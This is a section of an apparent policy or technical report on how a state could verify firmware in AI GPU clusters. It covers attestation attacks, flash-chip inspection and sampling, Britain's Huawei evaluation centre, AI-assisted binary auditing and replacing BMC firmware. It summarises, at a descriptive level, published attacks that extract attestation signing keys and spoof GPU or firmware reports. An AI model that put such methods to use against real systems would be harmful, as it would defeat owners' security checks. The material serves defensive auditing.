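Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the physical attack in *TEE.fail*, which they first published in 2025. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and used it to extract the key that Intel processors use to sign their reports, even though the machines' security status was fully up to date. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

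With the stolen key, the team could sign false reports about the host. They could also present a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own, and so pass Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection. This worked because the GPU's report was genuine and nothing reliably tied that GPU to the machine being checked.

Intel (2025) responded that its products are still not designed to stop such physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption that makes the attack possible. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic and proposes that the organisation that owns the machines vouch for them instead. It would sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and verifiers would reject any processor without one. In Sakurai's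 tests on Intel systems, this added about five milliseconds to each check.

A state is better placed to use this defence than a cloud customer, because it controls the building and can register every processor on arrival. The prototype covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, but the identity certificates in Nvidia's GPUs would allow a similar register. But Sakurai excludes tampering in the supply chain. If somebody altered a machine before delivery, the state would register the altered machine.

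The software attack requires no physical access and affects AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives the report-signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version, so that a node with old firmware cannot sign as if it were running a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret, from which they could derive the key for any version. A node could then run old, vulnerable firmware and present a valid report for the latest release.

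An attacker would need full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware chip. Shen and Qin used the server's own BMC for this. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, which a new GPU rack would not contain, though a state's older servers might.

Neither team forged a report from a GPU or from one of Nvidia's external roots of trust. An attacker might be able to do so by opening a GPU and probing its internal connections, but Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its threat model.

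### Reading the flash chips directly

An owner who doubts the reports can compare them with the firmware stored on the board. A technician takes the node out of service, disconnects the power, and uses a reader to copy the contents of each flash chip, either in place or after unsoldering the chip. This bypasses the node's BMC, its root of trust and the manufacturer's keys.

The state can compare the copy of a node's firmware with the firmware in the supplier's update file, if that can be extracted. Otherwise it can compare copies from identical nodes with each other, which would expose a few machines altered in transit but not a change made to all of them at the factory.

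Reading the chips would have caught an implant such as iLOBleed. Inspectors might also find code hidden among stored settings, which a hash of the firmware image doesn't cover. But settings, logs and passwords legitimately differ between nodes, so inspectors have to examine those areas separately instead of comparing one hash for the whole chip.

The method misses anything stored inside a processor. Nvidia's external roots of trust keep their own firmware in internal memory, and AMD's processors store their first start-up code internally too. The method would also miss the GSP firmware, which comes with the driver and would not be on the GPU board. Some images in flash are encrypted, as Shen and Qin found with AMD's security processor. An inspector could tell whether an encrypted image had changed but could not read it.

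Altered hardware could defeat the comparison. A modified flash chip, or a component hidden between the chip and the rest of the board, might give the inspector's reader a clean image and the server a different one. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a custom circuit board that sits between a flash chip and a laptop's mainboard, built to attack protection against restoring old data. That device is easy to see, but finding a miniature version could require X-rays or a close comparison with a board known to be good.

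Labour is the main cost. In one GB200 switch tray, each of the five components with an external root of trust has two flash stores, so a full inspection requires copying ten stores. Removing a tray also interrupts any job that uses it, and careless handling can damage the board. A practised technician with the right adapters could plausibly average two hours per node, though this figure is an assumption and the first nodes would take far longer.

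### How many nodes to inspect

Since reading every node would take years, a state would have to choose some at random. Suppose a cluster has *N* nodes, of which *k* are altered, and inspectors examine *n*. Any one altered node escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *k* escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)*ᵏ*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the sample that finds at least one altered node with 95 percent probability:

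*n* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

The approximation errs slightly on the safe side. For a cluster of 10,000 nodes and two hours per inspection, the results are as follows.

| Altered nodes | Nodes to inspect | Hours of work | Time for one technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 19,000 | About ten years |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 5,180 | Almost three years |
| 100 | About 295 | 590 | About four months |

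Sampling is therefore efficient at detecting large-scale tampering but nearly useless against a spy who needs only one node. The state can spread inspections over time, but this does not reduce the total work. If ten nodes were altered and inspectors drew a new random sample of 295 every quarter, each round would have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take ten rounds, or two and a half years.

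The formula assumes that an inspection always detects an altered node. If inspections detect only half of the altered nodes they examine, the required sample doubles, to about 590 nodes when 100 are altered and 5,180 when ten are. If a single node is altered, inspecting the whole cluster would give a 50% chance of finding it. No sample is large enough to find an implant in memory that the inspection cannot read.

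The choice of nodes also has to be unpredictable. If a supplier knew which racks the inspectors would open, it could put compromised firmware only in the others. The state should therefore draw the sample itself, after delivery, and include the spare parts.

Chip reading is most useful for checking attestation, which can cover every node but might be false. If inspectors read the chips on 295 randomly chosen nodes and the contents all match what the nodes reported, the state can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 100 of its 10,000 nodes are misreporting the contents of those chips. This again assumes that nobody has altered the chips to give false readings.

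## Auditing what a firmware image does

Attestation and chip reading can show which firmware image a node runs, but somebody has to examine the image's code to learn what it does. That work takes the same amount of time whether one node or 25,000 nodes run the image.

Suppose a cluster has *N* nodes, and checking one node costs *c*. For each distinct image *i*, let *Aᵢ* be the cost of the first audit, *uᵢ* the number of updates in the period, and *Bᵢ* the cost of reviewing one update. The total cost is then

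*N* · *c* + Σ (*Aᵢ* + *uᵢ* · *Bᵢ*)

Only the first term grows with the size of the cluster. At two hours per compute tray, copying the flash chips takes 36 hours for one 72-GPU rack and about 50,000 hours for the 1,389 racks of a 100,000-GPU cluster. Auditing the images takes the same time in both cases if every rack has the same parts and firmware versions.

A state that buys servers from two brands to avoid depending on one has more firmware to audit, because the second brand has its own BMC and start-up firmware. Two friendly governments with the same racks could divide the auditing of the images between them if each trusted the other's auditors.

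There are three main ways to examine an image.

| Method | What the auditors work from | Whose consent they need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source access | The supplier's source code and build tools | The supplier's | The source may not match the shipped binary |
| Independent laboratory | Usually the source, under a confidentiality agreement | The supplier's, which normally hires the laboratory | The buyer sees only a summary |
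| Reverse engineering | The machine code as shipped | Nobody's in practice, though licence terms may forbid it | Slow, and impossible while the image is encrypted |

In reverse engineering, a program called a decompiler turns machine code back into approximate source code. The output lacks the programmers' comments and most names, so analysts have to work out what each function is for. The advantage is that they read the code the device actually runs. Nvidia's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's BMC firmware this way.

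### Independent laboratory review

In 2023, the Open Compute Project announced the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.), a shared system for laboratory reviews. Engineers from Google and Microsoft lead it. One aim is to reduce redundant security assessments, so that a manufacturer does not need a separate audit for every large customer (Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE*). The programme covers firmware for processors, GPUs, network controllers and storage devices (Open Compute Project's *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program*).

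The manufacturer hires an approved laboratory. NCC Group's *OCP SAFE How To* explains that each review starts with a threat model, which describes the attacks the device should withstand and determines what the laboratory concentrates on. The manufacturer receives a confidential full report, and the laboratory signs a short one for publication. The short report includes a hash of the reviewed firmware, which an owner could compare with the hash in a node's attestation report. When the manufacturer later changes the firmware, the laboratory can review only the changes.

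The depth of the laboratory's review depends on the scope the manufacturer chooses. Scope 3 covers physical attacks on parts such as the root of trust and the circuits that hold long-term secrets. For this scope, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) also recommends reviewing the chip's circuit description, which few buyers could do themselves.

One early review is public in full. NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, for Microsoft in August and September 2023. The 71-page report describes individual findings in Caliptra's read-only start-up code and a supporting software library. Publishing it revealed little that was secret, because Caliptra's source code is open. For closed firmware, a buyer would normally see only the short report, unless the purchase contract entitled it to the full one.

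The programme's participants describe the result of a review differently. Microsoft writes that the laboratory provides a signed statement attesting to the component's quality. NCC Group says that nobody passes or fails, and that a review shows only that somebody examined the firmware using a common method. A device with serious flaws can have a valid report, so a buyer should rely on NCC Group's description and read the list of unfixed problems.

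NCC Group also helped to create the programme and, like other laboratories, earns money from reviews under it. This arrangement is normal in product testing and probably works well against carelessness. It protects less well against a supplier acting under government orders, which could show the laboratory clean source code and ship different firmware. A state could reduce that risk by choosing the laboratory itself and requiring the laboratory to build the firmware from the source code it had read.

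### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain made the best-documented attempt by a state to audit a foreign supplier's closed code. British telecoms operators had installed equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, throughout their networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff examined Huawei's products and source code for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and later for its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

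The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013) reports that Huawei paid for all of it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted in 2013 that such a centre could be independent. It recommended that GCHQ employ the staff or, at least, that the government strengthen its oversight and play a larger part in choosing staff (UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013)). The government chose stronger oversight. GCHQ directed the appointment of senior staff, and in 2014 an Oversight Board began to supervise the centre. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

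Finding staff was difficult. Everyone needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and new recruits typically worked under escort for six months while waiting for it. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), and had dismissed one recruit who failed the vetting. Its budget rose 60 percent that year, partly because it moved to a larger building. Huawei accredited the building to hold all its source code, and the staff could set up copies of several operators' networks there at once.

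The centre aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

| Year | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source code | Board's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Still 1, with work on others unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24, because of the pandemic | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

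The centre had 38 or 39 staff and completed about one product evaluation per employee in a normal year. They also assessed whole networks, checked Huawei's repairs and developed their own analysis tools, so an evaluation took less than a year of one person's work.

Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found it sound, with small exceptions. But the centre relied on Huawei to supply everything it tested. In 2020, the hardware arrived late for six of its nine requests, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), though the board found that the delays had not harmed the work. A contract dispute also limited, in practice, the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

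### Matching source code to the shipped binary

Reading source code is of little use if the equipment runs something else. The strictest test is a reproducible build, in which auditors compile the source themselves and check that the result exactly matches the supplier's binary. Compilers often insert the build time or folder names, and some process files in a varying order, so the supplier has to remove or record these variations. The auditors also have to leave the signature out of the comparison, because only the supplier can produce it.

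HCSEC accepted a weaker standard called binary equivalence, under which the two binaries may differ if the engineers can explain every difference. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought, so the centre could not build the complete product. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and build environments, and the centre seems to have received the full code from 2017.

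The centre then matched one product, a device for broadband networks, but no British operator could deploy that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their equipment. Work on three more products showed that the underlying problem was Huawei's build process. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could turn the same source into different binaries. The HCSEC Oversight Board doubted that further matching was worthwhile until Huawei had rebuilt the whole process.

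By the end of 2019, eight years after its first attempt, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had confirmed equivalence for eight product builds. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), each match still required a special project, whereas a well-run build process would have produced it routinely.

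A state might be able to audit BMC firmware sooner than other device firmware, because OpenBMC's source is public and its build system, Yocto, has tools for making builds reproducible. The state could require a server maker to hand over its modified source, settings and build instructions, then build the firmware itself and compare the result with the image on delivered nodes. The Linux kernel's licence already obliges manufacturers to give customers the kernel's source, but not the source of the separate programs they add.

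A firmware image that exactly matches an independent build can still contain malicious code. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems, hid malicious code in test files and put the script that activated it only in the release archive. Everyone who built the program from that archive would have got the same infected binary. A compromised compiler could also add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984. The usual defence is to rebuild the compiler with an unrelated one and compare the results.

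### What the centre found

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and many more in 2019. The problems included default passwords and memory errors in code that anybody on the network could reach, much like the flaws in BMCs.

The most detailed evidence comes from two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library, and a product normally needs one current copy of it. The older version had 70 full copies of four OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies. Huawei had reduced these to six full and 17 partial copies in the newer version, but that version still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

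The centre also counted calls to memory functions that Huawei's own rules prohibited because they do not check lengths. In the binary on one circuit board exposed to untrusted networks, 11 percent of direct calls for copying memory and 22 percent of those for copying text used unsafe functions. In places the source code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a reviewer who searched the source for prohibited names would have missed these calls, though they were visible in the binary. The oversight board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

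Some repairs caused new problems. In 2019, the centre found critical flaws in equipment for home broadband. Huawei fixed them on time but added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC demanded that Huawei rewrite the affected code.

The board first lowered its verdict in its 2018 report, saying it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated (Computing, *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*). It repeated the phrase in 2019 and 2020. The NCSC said even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. If necessary, the NCSC could have directed Huawei on how to repair equipment already in Britain, but it expected more trouble with products that nobody had examined yet.

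The board regarded the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working, which is a fair defence of the auditors. They learned a great deal about the equipment, got hundreds of flaws repaired, and gave the government good grounds for its doubts. But they could not improve Huawei's engineering. In 2018 the company promised to spend two billion dollars over five years on improving its software, and two years later the board still saw no overall improvement.

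American export controls hindered the audit more than any problem in the code did. In May 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, which began replacing its American components. The centre then had to study new hardware as well as software, and expected to examine fewer products. After the United States tightened the rules in 2020, the NCSC worried that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products, and the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. The government has since closed the oversight committee, although Huawei equipment remains in use (TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*).

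### What carries over to server firmware

Like the equipment that HCSEC examined, a BMC typically runs old open-source components inside a closed product and often comes in many slightly different versions. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Auditors would face the same problem with the dozens of OpenBMC variants in AI racks.

A state auditing a cluster also has some advantages that the British did not. It can order every node with the same parts and install the same firmware version on all of them, which British operators had not done. BMC images are smaller than base station software, and much of their source code may be public.

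Huawei had more reason to cooperate with an audit than Nvidia would. It paid for Britain's evaluation centre, supplied its source code and sent engineers to answer questions, because it wanted to keep selling in Britain and reassure other customers. A state that buys a few thousand nodes has little to offer Nvidia in return for similar access, since Nvidia has plenty of other buyers. The state has a better chance with the makers of BMC firmware, who compete for orders. Even with a willing supplier and excellent analysts, the British took eight years to match eight builds to their source code.

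Suppliers have another reason to refuse to share their source code. A company that shows its code to one government makes it easier for that government's hackers to attack its other customers, and those customers might object. GCHQ, for example, had access to Huawei's code through the centre and also breaks into foreign networks.

### AI-assisted analysis of binaries

If the supplier doesn't cooperate, a state has to audit the firmware from its binaries, which until recently would have required many rare specialists. The 2026 runZero study of BMCs and similar devices suggests how much of this work AI models can now do. Its slides describe the method and the results.

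Moore's collection contains 282 firmware versions, totaling 61 gigabytes. Standard tools extracted a full file system from 168 of them, letting analysts see each program and settings file. A decompiler then produced 1,897 modules of approximate source code, and several AI models searched the same files for possible flaws.

The project used 38 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in about a month. Most of these came from the models rereading stored material, and the models wrote only 161 million. Half went on measuring how common the flaws were in the field. Unpacking and analysis, the stage closest to an audit, took 1.9 billion tokens, or about seven million per firmware version, which a government could easily afford.

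Sorting the results took far more effort. In mid-July the researchers counted 620 leads, 210 of which they could set aside quickly because they were already confirmed or belonged to familiar types such as default passwords. Two days later they made a separate count of leads under investigation and found 313, of which 273 were stuck. Because the counts come from different dates, they can't be combined with the study's 123 confirmed findings and 396 failed experiments to calculate a success rate.

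Some errors went unnoticed until late in the process. Of Moore's five examples of false leads, three got as far as a draft security advisory, and two went to a vendor, with caveats. The tools could also fail silently. In 14 of 24 runs on HPE's iLO4 firmware, the decompiler ran out of memory but still reported success. An audit team that trusted the log would have recorded code as examined even though part of the analysis had failed.

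Moore also gave one module of the iLO4 firmware to eight AI models and compared their answers on 12 issues that the team had checked line by line.

| Number of models that found the issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| All eight | 6 |
| Seven | 2 |
| Five | 1 |
| Three | 1 |
| One | 2 |

Together the models made 72 of the 96 possible discoveries (75 percent). That is impressive for machine code without comments, and newer models would probably do better. But the test covers a single module, and the score leaves out any flaws that all eight models and the researchers missed. Moore also had a category for models that reported a security check the code does not contain. This is the worst kind of mistake for an auditor, because it presents vulnerable code as safe.

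The team used agreement between models to filter out noise, which saves time when the aim is to find many flaws quickly. An auditor who wants to miss as little as possible also has to follow up leads that only one model produced, and sort through many more false alarms.

Auditors also need older methods alongside AI review. Reading the code turned up no known flaws in the open-source components bundled with the firmware, but a separate toolchain found nine candidates, seven of them of that type. The OpenSSL copies in Huawei's base station were the same kind of problem, and finding them by matching components against lists of known flaws takes little effort.

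### Images that nobody outside can open

The images without an ordinary file system fell into three groups, two of which analysts could still read. Some small devices, such as power units, run a single program without Linux. HPE's iLO firmware is also one large program, but the standard loader misread its layout and produced hundreds of false functions, so the team had to write its own loader.

Moore found no way to read Huawei's older BMC firmware from the file, because it is encrypted and the key is in a secure chip on the board. Shen and Qin also encountered encryption in AMD's processor firmware. Manufacturers encrypt images to keep competitors and attackers from studying them, but this also prevents the customer's auditors from doing so.

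A tender could require the decryption key so that auditors could decrypt the shipped firmware themselves. An unencrypted copy from the supplier would be a poorer substitute, because the auditors could not tell whether it had the same content as the encrypted file installed on the device.

### Bugs and disguised backdoors

After the 2019 report on HCSEC's work, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report attested that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors" (Huawei (2019)). The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. A few hundred ordinary defects could easily conceal a deliberate one, and the centre's findings could not rule that out.

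An auditor often does not need to know whether a flaw was deliberate, because the supplier has to repair a missing password check either way. Better bug-finding therefore catches some backdoors. All eight models in Moore's test noticed that the iLO4 code did not enforce its integrity check on every message, and they would have noticed the same flaw if a saboteur had introduced it.

But a success rate measured on accidental bugs will overstate how well the models find backdoors. Accidental bugs aren't designed to be hard to find, whereas a saboteur can run the same public models on a draft of the backdoor and rewrite it until none of them reports anything. The relevant results in Moore's test are therefore the two issues that seven of the eight models missed, rather than the average success rate of 75 percent.

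Some backdoors contain no programming error. In December 2015 the American network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls' operating system. Some of the code had been there for about three years. One change replaced a constant in the random number generator, which let whoever had chosen the new value decrypt customers' traffic. The surrounding code worked correctly, so a reader could have noticed the problem only by asking where the constant came from. Another change added a master password that looked like debugging text. Outside researchers found the password within days of Juniper's fix by comparing the old and new versions.

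Comparing versions and checking who made each change may be more useful against sabotage than reading finished code. In 2003 somebody added two lines to a copy of the Linux source code. The lines would have given any user full control, and they looked like a common typing mistake. Developers caught them because the change had no matching entry in the project's main records. The NCSC wanted to trace Huawei's binaries back to the code and the people who wrote it, partly to establish the cause of a flaw, but Huawei's disorderly records made that impossible for many products.

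A state can likewise ask its suppliers to list the changes in each release, explain every change to login, update or encryption code, and name whoever approved it. If a check disappears between two versions without a reason, auditors should investigate it as possible sabotage. These measures would not expose a backdoor present from the first version, or one in the silicon.

### Whether attackers gain as much

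Attackers can download most of the same firmware and use the same AI models as auditors. They need only one usable flaw in one product, while an auditor has to look for all of them. In the runZero project, turning flaws into working attacks used only six percent of the tokens.

Auditors do have some advantages over attackers. They may have the source code, and they know exactly which versions and settings their cluster uses. They can also make a flaw unreachable, for instance by switching off a service. An attacker still has to get onto the management network and, to exploit most of the flaws runZero found, needs a valid login.

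The balance between attackers and defenders depends mostly on who can repair the code. A company that writes its own firmware can use AI to find a flaw and fix it the same week. The owner of an imported node has to wait for its suppliers to fix it, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it in the meantime. Releasing the fix also helps attackers locate the flaw, because they can compare the new image with the old one, as happened to Juniper's customers.

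Better AI analysis of closed firmware probably helps attackers more at first. A state cannot prevent this by declining to audit, because its rivals will examine the images anyway. It can set repair deadlines in the purchase contract and keep its findings confidential until it has protected its own nodes. In 2019, the British delayed telling Huawei the details of a flaw so that they could protect their own systems first.

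### An illustrative estimate for one rack

The following estimate is for a GB200 rack. The list of components comes from Nvidia's release notes, with five additions: the GSP-RM image in the driver, the BlueField-3's Linux system, its BMC, its root of trust, and the operating system of the management switches. That makes 27 images, or fewer if some of the root-of-trust entries share an image.

These audit times are assumptions for experienced analysts with source access and AI tools. A small image takes one person-month to audit, a medium one takes six, and a large one takes twelve. Reviewing an update takes a fifth as long as the first audit. Nvidia issues about six releases a year, and the most frequently updated images change in nearly all of them.

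| Size of image | Examples | Images | Updates per image in a year | First audits, person-months | Update reviews, person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Roots of trust, logic chips, power supplies | 14 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Medium | BMCs, start-up firmware, adapters, GPU firmware | 9 | 4 | 54 | 43 |
| Large | NVOS, GSP-RM, the DPU's Linux system | 4 | 6 | 48 | 58 |
| Total | | 27 | | 116 | 104 |

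In the first year, the team would examine 27 original images and 74 updates, or 101 versions in total. This would take 220 person-months, or about 18 analysts working full-time for the year, roughly half the staff of HCSEC. The workload would be the same for 1,389 identical racks as for one.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If reviewing an update took half as long as the first audit, the team would need 31 people. If the analysts had only binaries and everything took three times as long, the team would need 55. AI could lower all of these figures considerably, but nobody has published a measurement of how much time it saves in a complete audit, as opposed to a search for flaws.

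The state could also cut the work by installing fewer updates. If it accepted two releases a year for the medium and large images, it would need about 13 people in the first year and fewer than four in later years, when only updates remained. But its nodes would run for up to six months with flaws that Nvidia had already fixed and that attackers could find by comparing the old and new versions.

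## Replacing the firmware or the controller chip

A state would have to write and sign its own firmware to stop depending on its suppliers for repairs. It could plausibly replace the software on a BMC and, with several years' work, the BMC chip too, but nobody outside Nvidia has managed to replace the firmware of a current Nvidia GPU.

### Open firmware for an existing BMC

OpenBMC is the natural starting point because its source is public and it covers most of a commercial BMC's functions, from fan control to the remote screen. But verified boot, the signature check at start-up, is still under "work in progress" on its feature list, so server makers have had to supply their own.

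OpenBMC belongs to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts shared software. Contributors elect a forum that sets the project's technical direction. Larabel (2024), in *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train*, reports that Intel, Microsoft, Google and Meta back it and that AMD uses it on reference boards. It also has users outside the United States. A directory listing in the Chinese tutorial *【BMC】OpenBMC使用基础(WSL2版本)* shows separate layers of code for the Chinese companies ByteDance and Inspur and the Russian server maker Yadro.

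Anyone may copy OpenBMC's code, but a government cannot count on a permanent role in the project. In October 2024 the Linux kernel's developers removed about a dozen Russian maintainers because of sanctions. Russian companies could still download the kernel, but they had less say in what went into it. A state in the same position with OpenBMC would have to keep its own copy and merge other developers' fixes into it.

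Nvidia's BMC software is an adapted version of OpenBMC. NVIDIA's *BMC Management* confirms this for BlueField, and Larabel reported it for Nvidia's high-end AI servers. In *Adapting OpenBMC for NVIDIA Platforms* (Open Source Firmware Conference, 2024), Nvidia presented several additions, including a faster way to collect the measurements used for power and temperature control. The company kept many such changes as its own patches. A later Open Source Firmware Conference talk, *NVIDIA's OpenBMC Contributions and the Road Ahead*, described moving more of the work into the public project.

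The public OpenBMC code includes a start-up routine for the GB200 board that resets its USB hubs, checks whether the second management controller (HMC) is present, and connects signals to the FPGA. Tanous created the repository for such routines while working at Nvidia (*Platform init design*, 2025). Other parts of the firmware are harder for outsiders to build. Nvidia's *nsmd*, a program for managing Nvidia devices, is public, but its build instructions fetch one file from an internal company server, so an outside engineer would need to find or write a substitute.

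### What porting to one board requires

Many boards use the same BMC chip, such as the AST2600, but wire it differently, so firmware that runs well on one server might leave another without working fans. Porting the firmware to another board requires at least the following:

| What the engineers need | Why | Where they could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the board | Linux has to know which chips connect to the BMC, and how | Circuit diagrams, or the Linux source for boards already supported |
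| Sensor and fan tables | The BMC needs the right limits for each temperature and voltage | The manufacturer, for that board in that chassis |
| The power-on sequence | Parts have to start in a fixed order | The manufacturer |
| Programs for special components | GPUs and logic chips use their makers' own commands | The component's maker |
| An accepted signing key | The root of trust rejects any other image | Whoever controls the board's keys |

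OpenBMC's maintainers call a port "a non-trivial undertaking". They say it can be done without the manufacturer's documents, by reverse engineering, but that this is much harder and riskier for the hardware. They also warn that supporting a board does not mean supporting the complete server. A typical symptom of incomplete support is fans that run at full speed all the time. In a liquid-cooled GB200 tray, a port that misread the leak sensors could be far more expensive.

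Even Nvidia's engineers have to coordinate changes in many places. One addition to OpenBMC for reading an adapter's traffic counters came with changes to the shared interface definitions, the board descriptions and the main build. The test build also needed a hardware description still under review for the Linux kernel, and patches to a program that carries messages between components. A state would need people who could follow all these changes and test each new combination on real machines.

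The other work in the table is worth doing only if the key in the last row is available. Nvidia holds that key for a DGX GB200 rack, so even a perfect port would never start. A state might negotiate a key for the main BMC of a tray built by another manufacturer. A rack with one DPU per tray has 71 controllers. Of these, 18 are main tray BMCs and eight are in power shelves and management switches, which other companies can supply. Nvidia provides the firmware for the other 45, which are the HMCs and the BMCs of the DPUs and switch trays. A very successful negotiation would therefore open up about a third of the rack's controllers.

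The state would then also be responsible for the firmware's flaws, including those that runZero found in OpenBMC in 2026. It could remove IPMI, the virtual disks and anything else it did not use, without needing a supplier's agreement. But the firmware would have to be ported to each new server model, and a manufacturer might refuse to repair a node if the customer's code controlled its fans.

### Management hardware designed by large buyers

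A few buyers went further and designed the hardware that controls their servers. Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in 2015, and launched the complete Nitro system two years later. Nitro cards took over networking, storage and management from the host. A security chip on the server board stops the host from altering the board's firmware. In 2023 Amazon told CNBC that it had more than 20 million Nitro chips in use, with at least one in every server.

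NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture for Amazon that year and found no gap that would let Amazon's staff read a customer's data, though an architecture review is weaker evidence than a code audit. Amazon's GB200 service, which opened in July 2025, is more useful evidence for a state. Amazon used its own cards in those machines instead of the Nvidia adapters and DPUs that other buyers have. This replaced two of the closed devices in the node, but the GPUs still run Nvidia's firmware.

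Google changed less at first. Its Titan chip, announced in 2017, sits between a server's boot flash and the processor that reads it, and checks the boot code. This let Google keep using another company's BMC chip while deciding which code the chip would run. A state could copy that approach sooner than it could design a new BMC, but only on boards designed to hold the extra chip.

Replacing the BMC does not require the scale of Amazon and Google, which buy servers by the million. Oxide, a Californian start-up founded in 2019, had fewer than a hundred employees when it designed a complete rack around AMD processors, and it shipped the first one in 2023. In place of a BMC, each server has a service processor, an ordinary microcontroller running a small operating system that Oxide wrote and published. It has no IPMI, remote screen or virtual disks, so it avoids the errors that researchers keep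 finding in those features. Oxide also did without the usual boot firmware from companies such as AMI.

Two closed layers remained. AMD's security processor still runs AMD's signed code before any Oxide code starts on the host. The other closed layer was in the root of trust, a microcontroller from the Dutch company NXP. In 2021, Oxide engineer Laura Abbott found undocumented hardware that could change how the chip's permanent start-up code behaved, and in 2022 she found a memory error in that code. NXP could correct the code only in newly made chips. Oxide found these problems because its engineers distrusted the chip enough to examine it closely, which few server makers would have done.

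Oxide has shown that a small, highly skilled team can replace a BMC if it designs the whole server. But Oxide built its server for ordinary cloud computing, and a state that wanted GPU racks would have to make its replacement fit a design that Nvidia largely dictates.

The Open Compute Project's secure control module standard puts the BMC and its security chips on a plug-in card with a fixed connector, so a buyer can change the controller without redesigning the main board. Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation to showcase LibreBMC, a fully open-source POWER-based BMC* (2022) describes such a card, LibreBMC, on which even the processor design was open. It ran OpenBMC on Microwatt, a volunteer-designed processor that can be loaded into a programmable chip.

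The manufacturer of a programmable chip does not know what circuit the customer will load, which makes it hard to hide a backdoor in the right place. But programmable chips are slower and more expensive than dedicated ones. LibreBMC was a demonstration with no announced production volume, but a government laboratory could build on it.

The price of a new controller chip depends heavily on volume. If we assume that a simple one costs 50 million dollars to develop, that would be 2.50 dollars per chip spread over Amazon's 20 million Nitro chips. A state with 200 racks, or 3,600 compute trays, could use it in at most 5,200 places by the count above, at about 9,600 dollars each. That is a lot for a part that Nvidia considers inexpensive, but it would add only about 3 percent to the 1.56 billion dollars that 200 racks cost at 7.8 million each. A rich state could afford this. Time is the harder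 constraint, because Nvidia brings out a new rack generation roughly every year.

### Huawei's BMC chips and openUBMC

China has gone furthest in replacing BMC firmware and chips with domestic ones, and Huawei has done most of that work. The company began developing servers in 2003, according to openUBMC (2025), and it makes its own BMC chips, the Hi171x series, to manage servers built around its Kunpeng processors.

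In these servers the BMC is also a root of trust for the host. Huawei's *Secure Boot* describes a chain of signature checks that begins in the BMC chip and continues to the host's start-up firmware. The Kunpeng processor runs a second chain. Only officially released software passes the mandatory checks, so a Chinese ministry that buys such a server cannot install its own firmware, much like Nvidia's customers. The check on the operating system's loader is optional and off by default.

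Huawei's *Secure Boot Application for Partners' BMC* describes a partner mode for server makers that write their own BMC software. This mode extends the chain of trust to the partner's certificate, so the partner can sign its own firmware. The chip accepts the certificate because someone, presumably Huawei, has signed its digest. A state could ask for the same arrangement in a tender. It could then repair most of the BMC's code, although Huawei would still control the first stages and have the power to admit new partners.

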